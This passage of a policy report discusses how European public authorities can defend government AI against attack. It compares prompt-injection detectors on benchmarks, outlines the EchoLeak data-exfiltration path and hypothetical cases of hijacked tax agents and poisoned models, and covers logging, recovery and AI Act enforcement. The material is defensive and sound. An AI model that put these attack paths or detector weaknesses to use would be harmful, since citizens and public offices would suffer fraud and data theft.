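| Narrower scope and an independent second detector | 7.2 | 0.5 | 94% |

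How much a second detector helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. *WAInjectBench* (2025) tested several detectors on text that web agents read. When an alarm from any one of them counted, the combined false-alarm rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates, so the detectors were mostly flagging different harmless texts. An office that requires two detectors to agree should therefore lose most of its false alarms, while one that blocks whatever either flags will have about twice as many as with a single detector.

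Attackers can exploit the agreement rule, because a letter that fools one detector gets through. A different kind of second check may be harder to fool, such as one that looks at what the agent does after reading the letter. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that checking the model's response helped the system recover when it had filtered the input too aggressively. The complete defence still wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrievals, which would be 5,700 a day in this example.

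Narrowing the scope reduces detection more, because two of the ten malicious documents go unread, but those two reach systems that can do less with them. Checking fewer than 60 alarms would take about two hours a day, which seems a better use of staff than 34 hours spent mostly on harmless mail.

### How good the detectors are

The assumption of 95% detection is generous. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors on the output of an agent's tools. Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task without any attack to get harmless examples, then repeated the calls with attacks planted and labelled as injected every output that changed. The table shows the share of attacks that four of the detectors caught at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text.

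| Detector | AgentDojo (simulated office, banking and travel tasks) | τ-bench (simulated customer service) | BIPIA (emails, tables and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

A buyer who looked only at BIPIA results would choose PIGuard, which caught almost no attacks on AgentDojo. Liu's explanation is that detectors work on text that resembles their training data. PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapts to a particular detector would evade it more often than these figures suggest.

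False-alarm rates varied even more. At default settings, some detectors flagged no harmless tool outputs and one flagged over 90%. PIGuard classified the message "Password updated" as an attack with complete confidence. One product flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 67% of the outputs in τ-bench, so a buyer who tested it only on web pages would have missed the problem.

A perfect score in such a test is still weak evidence that a detector would raise few false alarms in a government office. Four detectors had no false alarms on the 1,533 harmless outputs in τ-bench. Even if those outputs were a random sample of an office's documents, the true rate could be as high as 0.2%, or 200 false alarms a day in the example. To show that a detector flags fewer than one in 10,500 harmless documents, a tester would need to run it on more than 31,000 of them without a false alarm.

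Some developers calibrate on far less data. *PVDetector* (2026) describes a detector for agents with a single purpose, which narrows what counts as normal. Its developers set the threshold so that the detector flagged at most one of 100 harmless requests. With so few requests, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 5%.

A document's subject can also affect whether a detector wrongly flags it. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a common measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. It still wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless security-related texts. They chose these texts to be difficult, so an ordinary office should not expect the same rate, but a CSIRT or a police cybercrime unit handles such texts all day. The test also covers only English, while most European offices receive letters in other languages.

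An authority should test a detector on several thousand of its own documents before buying it. A national body could help by collecting attack examples in the country's languages, since a single office is unlikely to have enough of them.

### What limits monitoring

Citizens tell government chatbots about debts, illnesses and divorces. A log complete enough to reconstruct an attack also contains those conversations. If a national security agency could read them, some people would stop asking the chatbots for help, and the agency would hold personal data it rarely needs.

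An authority can keep the full text for a limited time and send the CSIRT only versions, tool calls, alarm counts and fingerprints of suspicious passages. If the same fingerprint turned up in several offices, the CSIRT would know, without reading the text, that someone was sending the same passage to all of them. Changing one character produces a different fingerprint, so this works only against attackers careless enough to reuse a passage unchanged. To detect subtler attacks, an analyst has to read the documents, which the authority could release individually.

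Intruders may also want to steal or alter logs. NCSC-IE counts logs and telemetry (the technical data that a system reports about itself) among the data at risk, and warns that logs can remain undeleted after an office retires a system. To make alteration harder, an office can store in each log entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so that an entry changed later no longer matches its fingerprint. It should also send copies to a server that the agent's account cannot write to. If the office uses a language model to analyse its logs, hidden instructions in attackers' text can manipulate that model too.

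When an authority rents its AI system, the supplier may refuse to hand over logs because they reveal how the product works or contain other customers' data. The authority can then record what it sends and receives, but not which passages the supplier's search returned or whether the model changed. A small municipality has little power to insist on getting the logs, but a central purchasing body that buys for hundreds of municipalities could demand a standard set of records.

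Someone also has to review the alerts and act on them quickly. ENISA cites research by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which 75% of breaches had left traces in logs that should have raised suspicion, but the traces were scattered across different tools and nobody acted on them. In other industry research that ENISA cites, the median time from an intruder's first access to the theft of data was 72 minutes, so a review the next morning would often come too late.

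Half of the twelve Irish respondents named a lack of skilled staff as an obstacle to secure AI, and experts consulted by GAO mention the same shortage. An office might therefore first estimate how many alarms its staff can check properly each day, perhaps 50, and then set the detector's threshold and scope to raise about that many. It will miss some attacks, but it would probably miss more if the detector raised 1,000 alarms a day and nobody read them.

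National bodies see inside a system mainly after something has gone wrong. CSIRT Italia directly helped victims 55 times in 2025, and 56% of these cases were in central or local government. ACN's list of the 15 most common types of threat to public administration has no entry specific to AI.

### Sharing attack information across borders

CSIRTs already exchange large numbers of indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the address of a malicious server or the fingerprint of a harmful file. ACN shared more than 800,000 in 2025, up from about 125,000 the year before. It attributes the growth in its monitoring partly to more exchange with other countries. It also takes part in the EU's network of CSIRTs and in EU-CyCLONe, the network for large-scale cyber crises. In 2025 CSIRT Italia published 738 alerts and bulletins on its public website and 804 on a restricted portal.

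Indicators are less useful for attacks on AI because an attacker can reword or translate a hidden instruction in seconds. The path of the attack changes more slowly. In EchoLeak, it ran from an email through the assistant's search to an image link that carried the data out. If a CSIRT shares this path, the affected product and the control that would have stopped the attack, others can test for it however the email is worded.

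Common formats make such reports easier to compare. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) based its format for AI incidents on STIX 2.1, a standard that lets different organisations' software read the same descriptions of cyber threats. MITRE uses the format for its AI Incident Sharing scheme. According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident, and trusted contributors receive protected and anonymised data. European governments may hesitate to send details of their weaknesses to an American organisation, even anonymously.

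They can also use the catalogue without the scheme. MISP, a platform that CSIRTs use to exchange threat information, includes the MITRE ATLAS techniques as labels. If an analyst in Rome attaches the right label to a case, a colleague in Vienna can find that case when a similar letter arrives in German. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) adds AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, so CSIRTs that already use ATT&CK will find some AI techniques there too.

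## How should a national cybersecurity body plan for attacks on government AI?

When an authority discovers that someone has manipulated one of its AI systems, it needs to know at once who may switch the system off, where to find a clean copy and who will do the work by hand. A national cybersecurity body can help authorities settle this beforehand by ranking their systems, setting minimum controls, suggesting contract terms and organising exercises.

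On 30 June 2026, Ireland's NCSC published a risk assessment and a set of guidelines to help plan for attacks on government AI, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI guidelines set out for public-sector adoption* (2026). Both documents are advisory. The assessment describes what could go wrong, and the guidelines contain the controls.

To prepare the assessment, NCSC-IE reviewed standards and threat reports, discussed the assessment's design with a group of public sector representatives, surveyed the group and then interviewed some public bodies. The survey received only twelve replies, so the threats described in the assessment are mainly based on the literature and foreign incidents.

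The assessment follows an AI system through five phases:

- Design: nobody has analysed the threats or decided who is responsible.
- Development: attackers poison data or compromise components that nobody has checked.
- Deployment: interfaces are open to outsiders, or accounts have too much access.
- Maintenance: patches come late and few people watch how the system behaves.
- End of life: old models, logs and datasets stay on servers after the office stops using them.

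The last phase, when a system is retired, is easy to forget. In one of NCSC-IE's hypothetical cases, spies break into a water authority while it is replacing its AI systems. They alter a product that is about to be retired, and its false readings hide contaminated water.

### Ranking systems by harm

NCSC-IE lists six kinds of asset at risk: data, access rights, computer infrastructure, AI agents, working processes and suppliers. It does not estimate how likely each attack is or how much harm it would do, and it leaves each organisation to set its own priorities. That is reasonable given how little anyone knows about how often attacks happen, but a national body with a small staff still has to decide which organisations to help first.

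It could begin with the number of cases an attacker could affect:

cases affected = cases per day × working days until discovery

The figures in the table are invented.

| System | Cases per day | Days until discovery | Cases affected | Can the office undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits decisions | 2,000 | 30 | 60,000 | Partly, but people may have gone weeks without money |
| Tax refund agents | 500 | 2 | 1,000 | Often not, once criminals have moved the money |
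| Handbook assistant | 3,000 | 10 | 30,000 | Usually, by correcting the answer |

The handbook assistant should rank below the refund agents because most of its errors are easy to correct, even though it would rank far above them by numbers alone. Under the formula, halving the time to discovery also halves the number of cases, and is often easier than making the attack impossible.

### The manipulated refund agents

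In NCSC-IE's third scenario, a public body uses AI agents to handle tax filings. A commercial language model from OpenAI runs in the cloud, and open-source software connects it to the tax office's systems. The agents sort cases, apply the rules and carry out the next steps.

A cybercriminal exploits a flaw in the platform that coordinates the agents. The criminal makes the agents bypass the fraud checks, switch off warnings, start large numbers of automatic refunds and misclassify honest taxpayers' filings. The criminal also uses the agents' connections to copy taxpayers' data. The government loses revenue, staff have to audit the filings, and the office faces legal action and disruption to its normal work.

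The criminal does not have to fool the language model, so the weak point is again the agents' permissions, which let the same agents trigger a refund and disable the warnings about it. If a separate payment system checked every refund, and the agents' accounts could not change its settings, the criminal would have to break into that system too.

The payment system could also limit the total paid out each day. Suppose the office normally pays 500 refunds a day averaging €800, or €400,000 in all. With a daily limit of €480,000, a criminal could steal no more than that in a day, even by blocking every genuine refund. The office would have to raise the limit in the busy season, or honest taxpayers would wait longer for their money.

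The office would have to stop payments, revoke the agents' passwords and keys, rebuild the platform without the flaw, trace the refunds and re-examine the misclassified filings. Restoring the language model would not help, because nobody altered it.

### Minimum controls

The NCSC's guidelines consist of seven principles, each with questions for the office to answer. Two worked examples show how the answers depend on the system.

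| | Writing assistant for about 500 staff | Chatbot for a busy citizen information service |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The vendor | The department, using an open-source model on a private cloud |
| Data it can reach | Only what the user submits | Public information, plus internal guidance for caseworkers |
| Testing before full use | Four-week pilot | Simulated attacks by the department and by outside specialists, then a staged launch |
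| Main controls | Secure login, upload limits, monthly log review | Separate zones for public and internal versions, reviewed documents, a kill switch for each version |

The controls are proportionate, but the rule that staff may upload only documents they have inspected in full would be hard to follow. The rule is there because files can contain hidden text and tracked changes. Few people will check all of a 200-page bundle, so software that strips hidden content would be more reliable.

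The larger gap is in the examples. The writing assistant cannot open staff files, and the chatbot does not decide entitlements. NCSC-IE tells organisations to prioritise agents if they are exploring them, yet neither example covers an agent that changes records or a system that decides claims. A national body that adapts the guidelines should add an example of each.

NCSC based the guidelines largely on the European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025). ETSI is a European standards organisation for telecommunications and digital technology. The standard has 13 principles across the same five phases, and it assigns duties to developers, to the organisations that operate systems and to those that control the data. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It is separate from prEN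 18282, the draft standard written for the AI Act.

| Control | Irish guidelines ask whether | ETSI's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery plan | Disaster plans cover attacks on AI | Requires a plan that the organisation creates, tests and maintains |
| Clean version | The office can return to a known good state | Recommends it |
| Outside testers | An independent test or simulated attack has taken place | Recommends them |
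| Logs | They are detailed enough to reconstruct an incident | Requires logs, recommends analysing them |
| Model updates | The office retests after any update | Recommends that developers retest after major updates |

ETSI's wording suits a contract or an audit better, because a supplier either has a tested recovery plan or does not. But ETSI only recommends restoring a clean model, so an organisation could meet all of the requirements with a plan that leaves this step out. A national body could make the step compulsory for the systems it ranks highest. The Irish questions are easier for a small office to use, but an office can answer "yes" to most of them even if it has prepared very little.

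The United Kingdom instead started with a voluntary national code, the *Code of practice for the cyber security of AI*, written by its science and technology ministry, DSIT. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents supported the plan, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, ETSI then based its standard on the code and on the guidelines for secure AI development from the UK's NCSC and the American agency CISA.

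The British, Irish and ETSI documents agree partly because some are based on others, so their agreement should not count as three independent confirmations that the controls work. This agreement does help suppliers, who can prepare one set of evidence for customers in several countries.

### What to put in the contract

An authority that rents its AI depends on the vendor for logs, test access and warnings. NCSC advises offices to write their security requirements into the tender. It also tells them to examine the vendor's suppliers, including the company that built the model, and to ask for a component list, patching records and independent security reports.

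The right to logs should cover what the model read and which tools it used, in a format that the authority's software can open. A supplier's standard terms may forbid simulated attacks, so the contract should let the authority or the national body carry them out. It should also let them share the results with the CSIRT, because otherwise 50 offices might each pay to discover the same weakness.

An authority needs enough notice of a model change to test the new model and fix any problems. If a full retest takes ten working days, two weeks' notice leaves no time for fixes. ETSI recommends that developers offer early access to new models and numbered versions of their interfaces, so that customers can keep using the old model while they test the new one. An authority could ask for 30 days' notice and for both versions to run in parallel, with an exception for urgent security repairs.

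When the contract ends, NCSC wants the office to revoke every password and key and the supplier to confirm in writing that it has deleted the data. The office should also keep its original documents, instructions and test questions. Document assistants find relevant passages by searching texts stored as lists of numbers. Lists made by one model are generally useless to another, so a new supplier will have to process the originals again.

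A contract gives less protection against losing access to a foreign model. A supplier can promise compensation, but it can't keep serving a customer if its own government forbids it. The authority therefore needs a substitute that already works. In NCSC's chatbot example, the department runs an open-source model on a private cloud, so nobody abroad can switch it off. The department also plans how to replace the model if its developers abandon it or a serious flaw appears.

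A cheaper arrangement is to rent the main model and keep a downloaded one as a backup for essential tasks. Staff could run the same 200 test questions through both every quarter to find out which tasks the backup can take over. The backup may well be less capable, but a ministry that loses its main model could still answer common questions.

Italy is preparing more detailed rules for public buyers. AgID's *Bozza di linee guida per il procurement di IA nella Pubblica Amministrazione* (2026) has a long chapter on defining what an authority is buying, running AI tenders and cooperating with other administrations. According to AgID's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), the consultation on this draft and a companion draft on developing AI ran from 12 March to 11 April 2026. Italian law also requires AgID to consult the data protection authority and obtain an opinion from the Conferenza unificata,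 a joint body of the state, the regions and local government.

AgID has since published the final version of a third document, on adopting AI, which covers risk classification and cybersecurity, among other topics (Maci, 2026, *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA, ecco le linee guida AgID*, 10 November). Continuity of service and independence from suppliers are also central to AgID's approach (Meta, 2026, *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA*). The last confirmed stage for the procurement and development guidelines is the spring consultation, so buyers should treat them as drafts until AgID announces their adoption.

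### Testing and rehearsing

NCSC asks offices to set the pass mark before testing begins, because a team with a launch date to meet might otherwise accept a poor result. The tests should include prompt injection and attempts to extract hidden information. The office should also test the kill switch and check that it can return to an earlier version.

The software around an agent's model is also worth testing as if an attacker already controlled the model. A tester replaces the model with a short program that requests every forbidden action, such as opening a neighbour's file or changing a bank account. The permission checks should block each request. In the Irish tax scenario, the criminal also controls the platform, so the tester should repeat the requests using the platform's password. This test takes few resources and gives the same result every time, unlike a test of how well a model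 resists persuasion.

An exercise tests how people respond to an attack. Suppose the fraud team notices late on a Friday that refunds have doubled. The organisers tell the players that the supplier's contact is not answering and that the newest backup is corrupt. If the agents are sending out a false refund of €800 every ten seconds, a half-hour search for someone with the authority to stop them costs €144,000. The organisers should record how long it takes to stop the payments and to restore a clean platform, and how many filings staff can process by hand in the meantime.

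The national body also has to rehearse. ENISA warns that a surge of simultaneous incidents could exceed national capacity, and it recommends practising for one and deciding in advance which cases come first. If 50 offices that use the same assistant all report an attack on Monday, and ten analysts can each handle one case a day, the last offices will wait until Friday. Instead, one team could work with the supplier while another tells all 50 offices to disable the affected function. To do this, the national body needs an up-to-date list of who uses the product.

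### Recovering when a backup is not enough

Offices usually recover from ransomware by restoring their files. A manipulated AI system is harder to repair, because it may have kept running and made wrong decisions. Suppose an attacker alters the model in a benefits system that makes 2,000 decisions a day. If the office discovers this six weeks later, the system will have made 60,000 decisions over 30 working days.

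The office first has to find out when the tampering began. Daily fingerprints of the model file would show the date at once. If the office has only kept old copies of the model, it can run the same test cases through them, starting with the copy from the middle of the period. The result shows whether the change came before or after that copy was made. Each test halves the remaining period, so five tests can find the right day among 30. This works only if the test cases reveal the tampering and the attacker left the change in place.

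If an attack goes unnoticed for six weeks, an office that deletes its backups after 30 days will no longer have a clean copy. Each high-ranking system needs a few much older copies, stored where the system's own accounts cannot alter them. Before restoring one, the office must close the route the attacker used. It should also check the system's permissions, hidden instructions and document store, because the attacker may have changed those too.

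If the attacker poisoned the training data, an older copy of the model helps only if it predates the poisoning. Otherwise, the developer has to remove the bad records and retrain. ETSI notes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document the source of public training data and recommends recording the web address and date. A developer who learns that a website was compromised in March can then check whether the model was trained on data from it. When retraining, the developer should also leave out the benefits office's 60,000 suspect decisions, or the new model could learn the old one's errors.

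Reviewing those decisions takes the most work. If each case takes 20 minutes and caseworkers work seven and a half hours a day, 50 caseworkers would need almost 11 weeks to review all 60,000. But if the office stored the original applications, it can run them through the clean model and start with the cases where the result differs. In the table, the share of such cases is assumed to be 3%.

| Task | Cases | Caseworker days |
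|---|---|---|
| Review every decision | 60,000 | 2,667 |
| Review decisions that the clean model would change | 1,800 | 80 |
| Check a small random sample of the others | 300 | 13 |
| Check a larger random sample of the others | 3,000 | 133 |

Ten caseworkers could review the 1,800 cases in eight days. The samples check the method, because the stored applications may be incomplete or the attacker may have altered them. If the office found no errors in 300 sampled cases, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the other 58,200 decisions were wrong, which could still be almost 600 people. If it found none in 3,000 cases, that upper limit would fall to about 58 people.

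The office should first correct the cases of people who wrongly lost money, even if the deadline for an appeal has passed. Wrong approvals can usually wait, unless several payments went to the same bank account, since that account may lead to the attacker. A caseworker should decide every changed case, because the clean model also makes mistakes.

Meanwhile, 2,000 new cases arrive each day. Handling them all by hand would take 89 caseworkers. An office with 30 could decide 675 a day, so its backlog would grow by 1,325 a day and exceed 13,000 after two working weeks. Assigning caseworkers to the review would make the backlog grow faster. The plan should therefore specify which claims are urgent, whether existing payments continue automatically and when the office may pay a provisional amount. Few offices can triple their workforce in a week, so the plan should also identify where extra staff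 will come from.

### Patching before attackers get in

Attackers can turn a newly published vulnerability into a working attack within 15 minutes, according to industry research that ENISA cites in its July 2026 paper. They can compare the old and updated versions of a program to see what its maker fixed, then attack customers who have not installed the update. AI speeds up this work, and some attackers may have a working attack before any patch exists.

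Approving a patch can take longer than installing it. If a committee approves software changes once a week, a patch that arrives at a random time waits three and a half days on average. ENISA calls this an "Authority Gap" and suggests that critical services may have to install patches automatically. It also warns that a faulty update could break a system.

An authority could approve certain emergency patches in advance, such as those for internet-facing software that connects an agent to its tools. It could install those patches on a small part of the system first. Changing the language model should still require a full test, because it can alter every answer. While staff test a patch, the authority can suspend the agent's power to pay refunds or change records but let it continue to sort documents. Suspending those powers would have limited the damage in the Irish tax scenario if the flaw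 had already been public.

ENISA recommends that national authorities scan critical infrastructure for weaknesses, search for intruders and require operators to confirm their security arrangements in yearly audits. It also wants these authorities to be able to evaluate products that contain AI. This would help government AI most directly, because a national laboratory could test a popular assistant once for hundreds of municipalities. ENISA also wants agencies to use more AI in their own defences, which would add systems that attackers could manipulate. It asks for human oversight and tools that auditors can check.

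### What the Commission's plan covers

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, mainly covers attacks made with AI and the use of AI for defence. One sentence names data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks and prompt injection, and says organisations must assess and reduce these risks in line with the AI Act. None of the plan's nine key actions is specifically about protecting public authorities' AI from such attacks.

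The plan does offer some indirect help. It would create a European capacity to evaluate AI models, and some of the €200 million it mentions for research and development goes to the security of AI itself. The AI Act's main security duties for benefits systems do not apply until December 2027, and most assistants fall outside them. So although the Commission could argue that the act already deals with the subject, national bodies will have to fill the gap themselves for now.

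The Commission asks member states to urgently put NIS2 into effect, take advanced AI into account when they supervise organisations, and update their rules for reporting vulnerabilities. It also encourages them to use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security providers, for scanning and penetration tests. A national body could ask for its highest-ranking AI systems to be among the first tested.

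Five of the nine actions are due by the end of December 2026:

- guidance on how European organisations can get access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities
- a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity work
- a pilot campaign to repair important open-source software
- a competition to develop AI that helps fix vulnerabilities
- training modules for cybersecurity staff.

The access guidance is supposed to include measures for when a provider or a foreign government withdraws a model. The guidance concerns models used for cybersecurity, so a ministry that loses its document assistant would still have to find its own substitute. The open-source campaign may matter more to such a ministry, because many AI systems depend on free software that a few volunteers maintain.

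The plan sets dates but no targets for reducing harm, so meeting every deadline would not show that fewer attacks succeed. The Irish guidelines and ETSI's standard also report no results from organisations that have followed them, and the British consultation measured support for the code rather than its effects. Ireland's NCSC could begin to measure the effect of its guidelines by choosing 20 of 40 offices at random to receive help first, then running the same simulated attack at all 40. It could then compare how quickly the two groups stopped the system and restored a clean version.

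## Should the national cybersecurity body also enforce the AI Act?

Every EU member state needs a market surveillance authority for the AI Act, and governments have considerable freedom in choosing one. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, ACN, which also runs the national CSIRT. Combining the roles brings scarce expertise together, but an office that has just been attacked may hesitate to share details with an agency that can punish it.

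### What the act asks of a supervisor

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each state to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the outside bodies that assess AI products. These authorities must work independently and without bias. They need enough money and permanent staff who thoroughly understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, product safety and the relevant standards. A cybersecurity agency already has one of these specialisms but would have to acquire most of the others.

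A market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and training data of a high-risk system. It can also obtain the source code if it still cannot determine from documents and tests whether the system complies. When a system presents a risk, the authority can order the provider to correct or withdraw it.

Under Article 78, the authority may request only the data it strictly needs and must protect trade secrets and source code. A cybersecurity agency is used to guarding such material.

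Under Article 74(8), only a data protection authority or an equally independent body may supervise high-risk systems for law enforcement, border control, justice and elections. Benefits systems are not on that list, so a government may assign their supervision to one of its own agencies if the agency meets the less strict general requirement of independence.

### How Italy divides the work

Article 20 of Italy's AI law, Parlamento italiano's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), sets out the basic division. Legislative Decree 179/2026, in force since 23 October 2026, adds the detailed powers, according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*, an article on an Italian legal website.

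| Body | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| ACN | General market surveillance, inspections and sanctions, and contact with the EU |
| AgID, the digital agency | Notifying authority, and promotion of AI |
| Banca d'Italia, CONSOB and IVASS | Certain high-risk systems in banking, investment and insurance |
| Garante, the data protection authority | High-risk systems in the areas covered by Article 74(8) |

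None of the specialised supervisors covers a score for housing support, so ACN is responsible for it. Under data protection law, the Garante can still investigate how the score uses personal data.

The government's July draft of the decree describes ACN's powers more fully, although the final text may differ in places. According to the explanatory report in Governo italiano's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), supervisors could demand information from providers and inspect them remotely or on site, with or without notice. ACN could open proceedings after a serious incident report, a complaint, a tip from another authority or its own checks.

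ACN already supervises compliance with NIS2 and certifies cybersecurity products. Italian law also makes it the market surveillance authority for the Cyber Resilience Act, according to its annual report (Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale, 2026). A software company could therefore have to answer to ACN for an AI system, the product that contains it and the network on which it runs.

Article 6 of the law exempts ACN's own work to protect national security in cyberspace, though that work must still respect fundamental rights. If ACN used AI to search for foreign intruders, the law would not require it to inspect that system.

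### Germany, Slovenia and Ireland

Germany's cabinet approved a bill in February 2026 that would give the main role in enforcing the AI Act to the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways. An independent chamber within the agency would supervise the most sensitive uses, such as policing. The national cybersecurity body, the BSI, keeps its duties under NIS2. Slovenia also gave its communications regulator, AKOS, the leading role.

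Ireland spread enforcement more widely, naming 15 authorities in September 2025, including the Data Protection Commission, the Central Bank and the communications regulator. It also planned a central office to coordinate them. Ireland's NCSC, which wrote the guidelines for public bodies, was not among the 15, so it can advise those bodies without later having to decide whether to fine them.

The difference affects who receives the reports in a case like the manipulated benefits system. In Italy, the CSIRT report and the AI Act report would both go to ACN. In Germany, under the bill, the CSIRT report would go to the BSI and the AI Act report to the Bundesnetzagentur. In Ireland, the supplier would first have to find out which of the 15 authorities was responsible.

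### The case for one agency

Few people can test an AI agent for prompt injection, and governments compete with private companies to hire them. If a country had 12 such specialists and spread them across 15 authorities, at least three authorities would have none. A single agency could keep all 12 in one laboratory and assign them to both inspections and emergencies.

Italy's shortage is partly financial. In its opinion on the draft decree (*Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna*, 2026), the data protection authority, Garante Privacy, points to a clause that rules out extra public spending. It calls its own funding insufficient for its many tasks, including those under the AI Act. The Italian government acknowledges that AgID also has persistent staff shortages.

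But a regulator can use specialists who work for other bodies. The Italian draft would let ACN draw on the product safety authorities and the Guardia di finanza, the financial police. A telecoms regulator could borrow testers from a cybersecurity agency in the same way. The shortage of specialists is therefore a good reason to share a laboratory, but a weaker reason to let the body that owns it impose fines.

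A second advantage is a fuller view of incidents. Suppose a CSIRT learns that someone has used a letter to manipulate a ministry's AI assistant, while the market surveillance authority hears of wrong decisions by a benefits system built on the same model. An agency that did both jobs would already have both reports and might notice the connection, while separate agencies would have to exchange them first.

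Italy still needs some such exchanges because six bodies share the work. Article 7 of Governo italiano's *Schema di decreto legislativo* requires the notifying and market surveillance authorities to sign agreements on sharing information and responding rapidly to serious incidents. Countries with separate agencies could sign similar agreements that include the CSIRT.

A single agency could also act faster. If one of its CSIRT analysts found that someone had altered a benefits model, a colleague could order the provider to correct it the same day. The agency's lawyers would still need evidence that would stand up in court, and the benefits office should still have its own kill switch, because it would need to stop the model before the order arrived.

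### Would victims keep quiet?

In Italy, a serious incident report can start the procedure that leads to sanctions. Providers must send these reports, but fear of a fine gives them a reason to delay or to understate the harm. The effect on voluntary reports could be greater, because an office can choose not to send them.

Suppose each of 40 offices that receive the same malicious letter would report it to the CSIRT with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that the CSIRT hears of the attack from at least one office is:

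1 − (1 − r)⁴⁰

If r is 5%, the chance is 87%. If fear of sanctions halves r to 2.5%, the chance falls to 64%. With 200 offices, it would still be above 99% even at the lower r. Failing to report attacks therefore does the most harm when an attack has few targets, which is also when a CSIRT is least likely to learn of it another way.

There is little direct evidence on whether offices react like this. Italy looks like a useful test, because the Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale (ACN) could already impose sanctions under NIS2 while its CSIRT received incident reports. In 2025, ACN recorded 38% more malicious events than in 2024, and 7% more incidents with a confirmed impact. It attributes part of the increase to a rise in notifications under NIS2 and a 2024 Italian law.

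These figures suggest that ACN's power to punish has not stopped organisations from reporting. They don't show that it has no effect, because the law required more organisations to report at the same time. Reports might have risen faster if another agency had imposed the fines. A fair comparison would need similar offices with the same duties, some reporting to a body with sanctioning powers and some to a body without them.

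Outsiders who find flaws face a related problem, because ACN's national policy on disclosing vulnerabilities offers them anonymity on request but no protection from civil or criminal liability. Even when they ask for anonymity, ACN may process identifying details such as an internet address, and must pass them on when the law requires it, for instance if it suspects a crime. A researcher who had tricked a ministry's AI assistant into revealing data might therefore decide not to report the flaw.

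Governments can make reporting safer without moving the CSIRT to another agency. A recital of NIS2 suggests that states consider separating a CSIRT's operational work from supervision when the same authority does both. This would mean separate staff and case files, and a rule on when the two sides may share a report.

Under a 2023 agreement, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does not pass on what an organisation tells it in confidence to the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, without the organisation's consent. The regulator can also reduce a penalty because an organisation cooperated with the NCSC. A 2022 US law on incident reporting for critical infrastructure goes further by barring regulators from taking enforcement action based solely on a compulsory report.

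The AI Act contains a milder incentive to report. When an authority sets a fine, it must consider whether the offender reported the infringement and how well the offender cooperated. This helps an office that has already decided to report, but the office could still be fined.

Separation also reduces the benefit of having one agency, because ACN loses some of its joint view of incidents if inspectors can't read the CSIRT's files. ACN could keep the technical part of that view by letting both inspectors and the CSIRT see the affected product and the method of attack, while the CSIRT withheld the victim's name. Inspectors could then test the product at the supplier without using the victim's report against the victim.

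The CSIRT should still pass some reports to the inspectors. If an office had ignored a dangerous flaw for a year and people were losing benefits, secrecy would protect the office and harm those people. A rule could require the CSIRT to pass on cases of continuing serious harm, and offices should know this before they report. Reports that the AI Act makes compulsory would go to the inspectors in any case.

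### Security, rights and closeness to government

A system that scores benefits claimants can be well protected against attackers and still discriminate against single parents. An agency that mainly hires security engineers may be quicker to notice that someone has tampered with the system's weights than that those weights are unfair.

The way the Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale (ACN) describes its new role gives some support to this worry. Article 20 of the law makes ACN responsible for supervising AI systems generally, but ACN's report describes its powers as covering systems that threaten public safety, the resilience of digital infrastructure or the strategic interests of the state. The report also names the protection of fundamental rights as an aim of the law, so ACN has not overlooked the subject. Even so, an authority that understood its powers this narrowly might give low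 priority to a system that scores benefit claimants in a discriminatory way.

Article 3 of the Italian parliament's law calls cybersecurity an essential precondition for respecting rights when AI is used. That is true of the manipulated benefits system, where poor security led to wrongful refusals. But a secure system may still violate rights, so ACN would need staff who can recognise discrimination.

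Data protection authorities have asked to enforce the AI Act themselves. In March 2024, before the law passed, Italy's authority, the Garante, told the country's parliament and government that it had the expertise and independence to do so. In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board recommended that national data protection authorities supervise the sensitive uses in Article 74(8), and that governments consider them for other high-risk systems. These authorities had an interest in gaining new powers, but they also have long experience of investigating public bodies.

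In its November 2024 opinion on the Italian bill, the European Commission reminded Italy that whoever supervises AI in policing, border control, justice and elections must be as independent as a data protection authority. Italy's 2025 law still did not name the Garante, the country's data protection authority, as a market surveillance authority, but the 2026 decree does.

By July 2026 the Garante Privacy no longer contested ACN's general role. It found the draft decree broadly consistent with the AI Act and approved it on four conditions:

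- The Garante should be able to issue guidelines in its own area, as the other authorities can.
- Its own procedural rules should govern the fines it imposes.
- The decree should settle who is liable when the Garante itself assesses whether a product complies.
- The Garante should take part in the regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for testing AI, whenever a project uses personal data.

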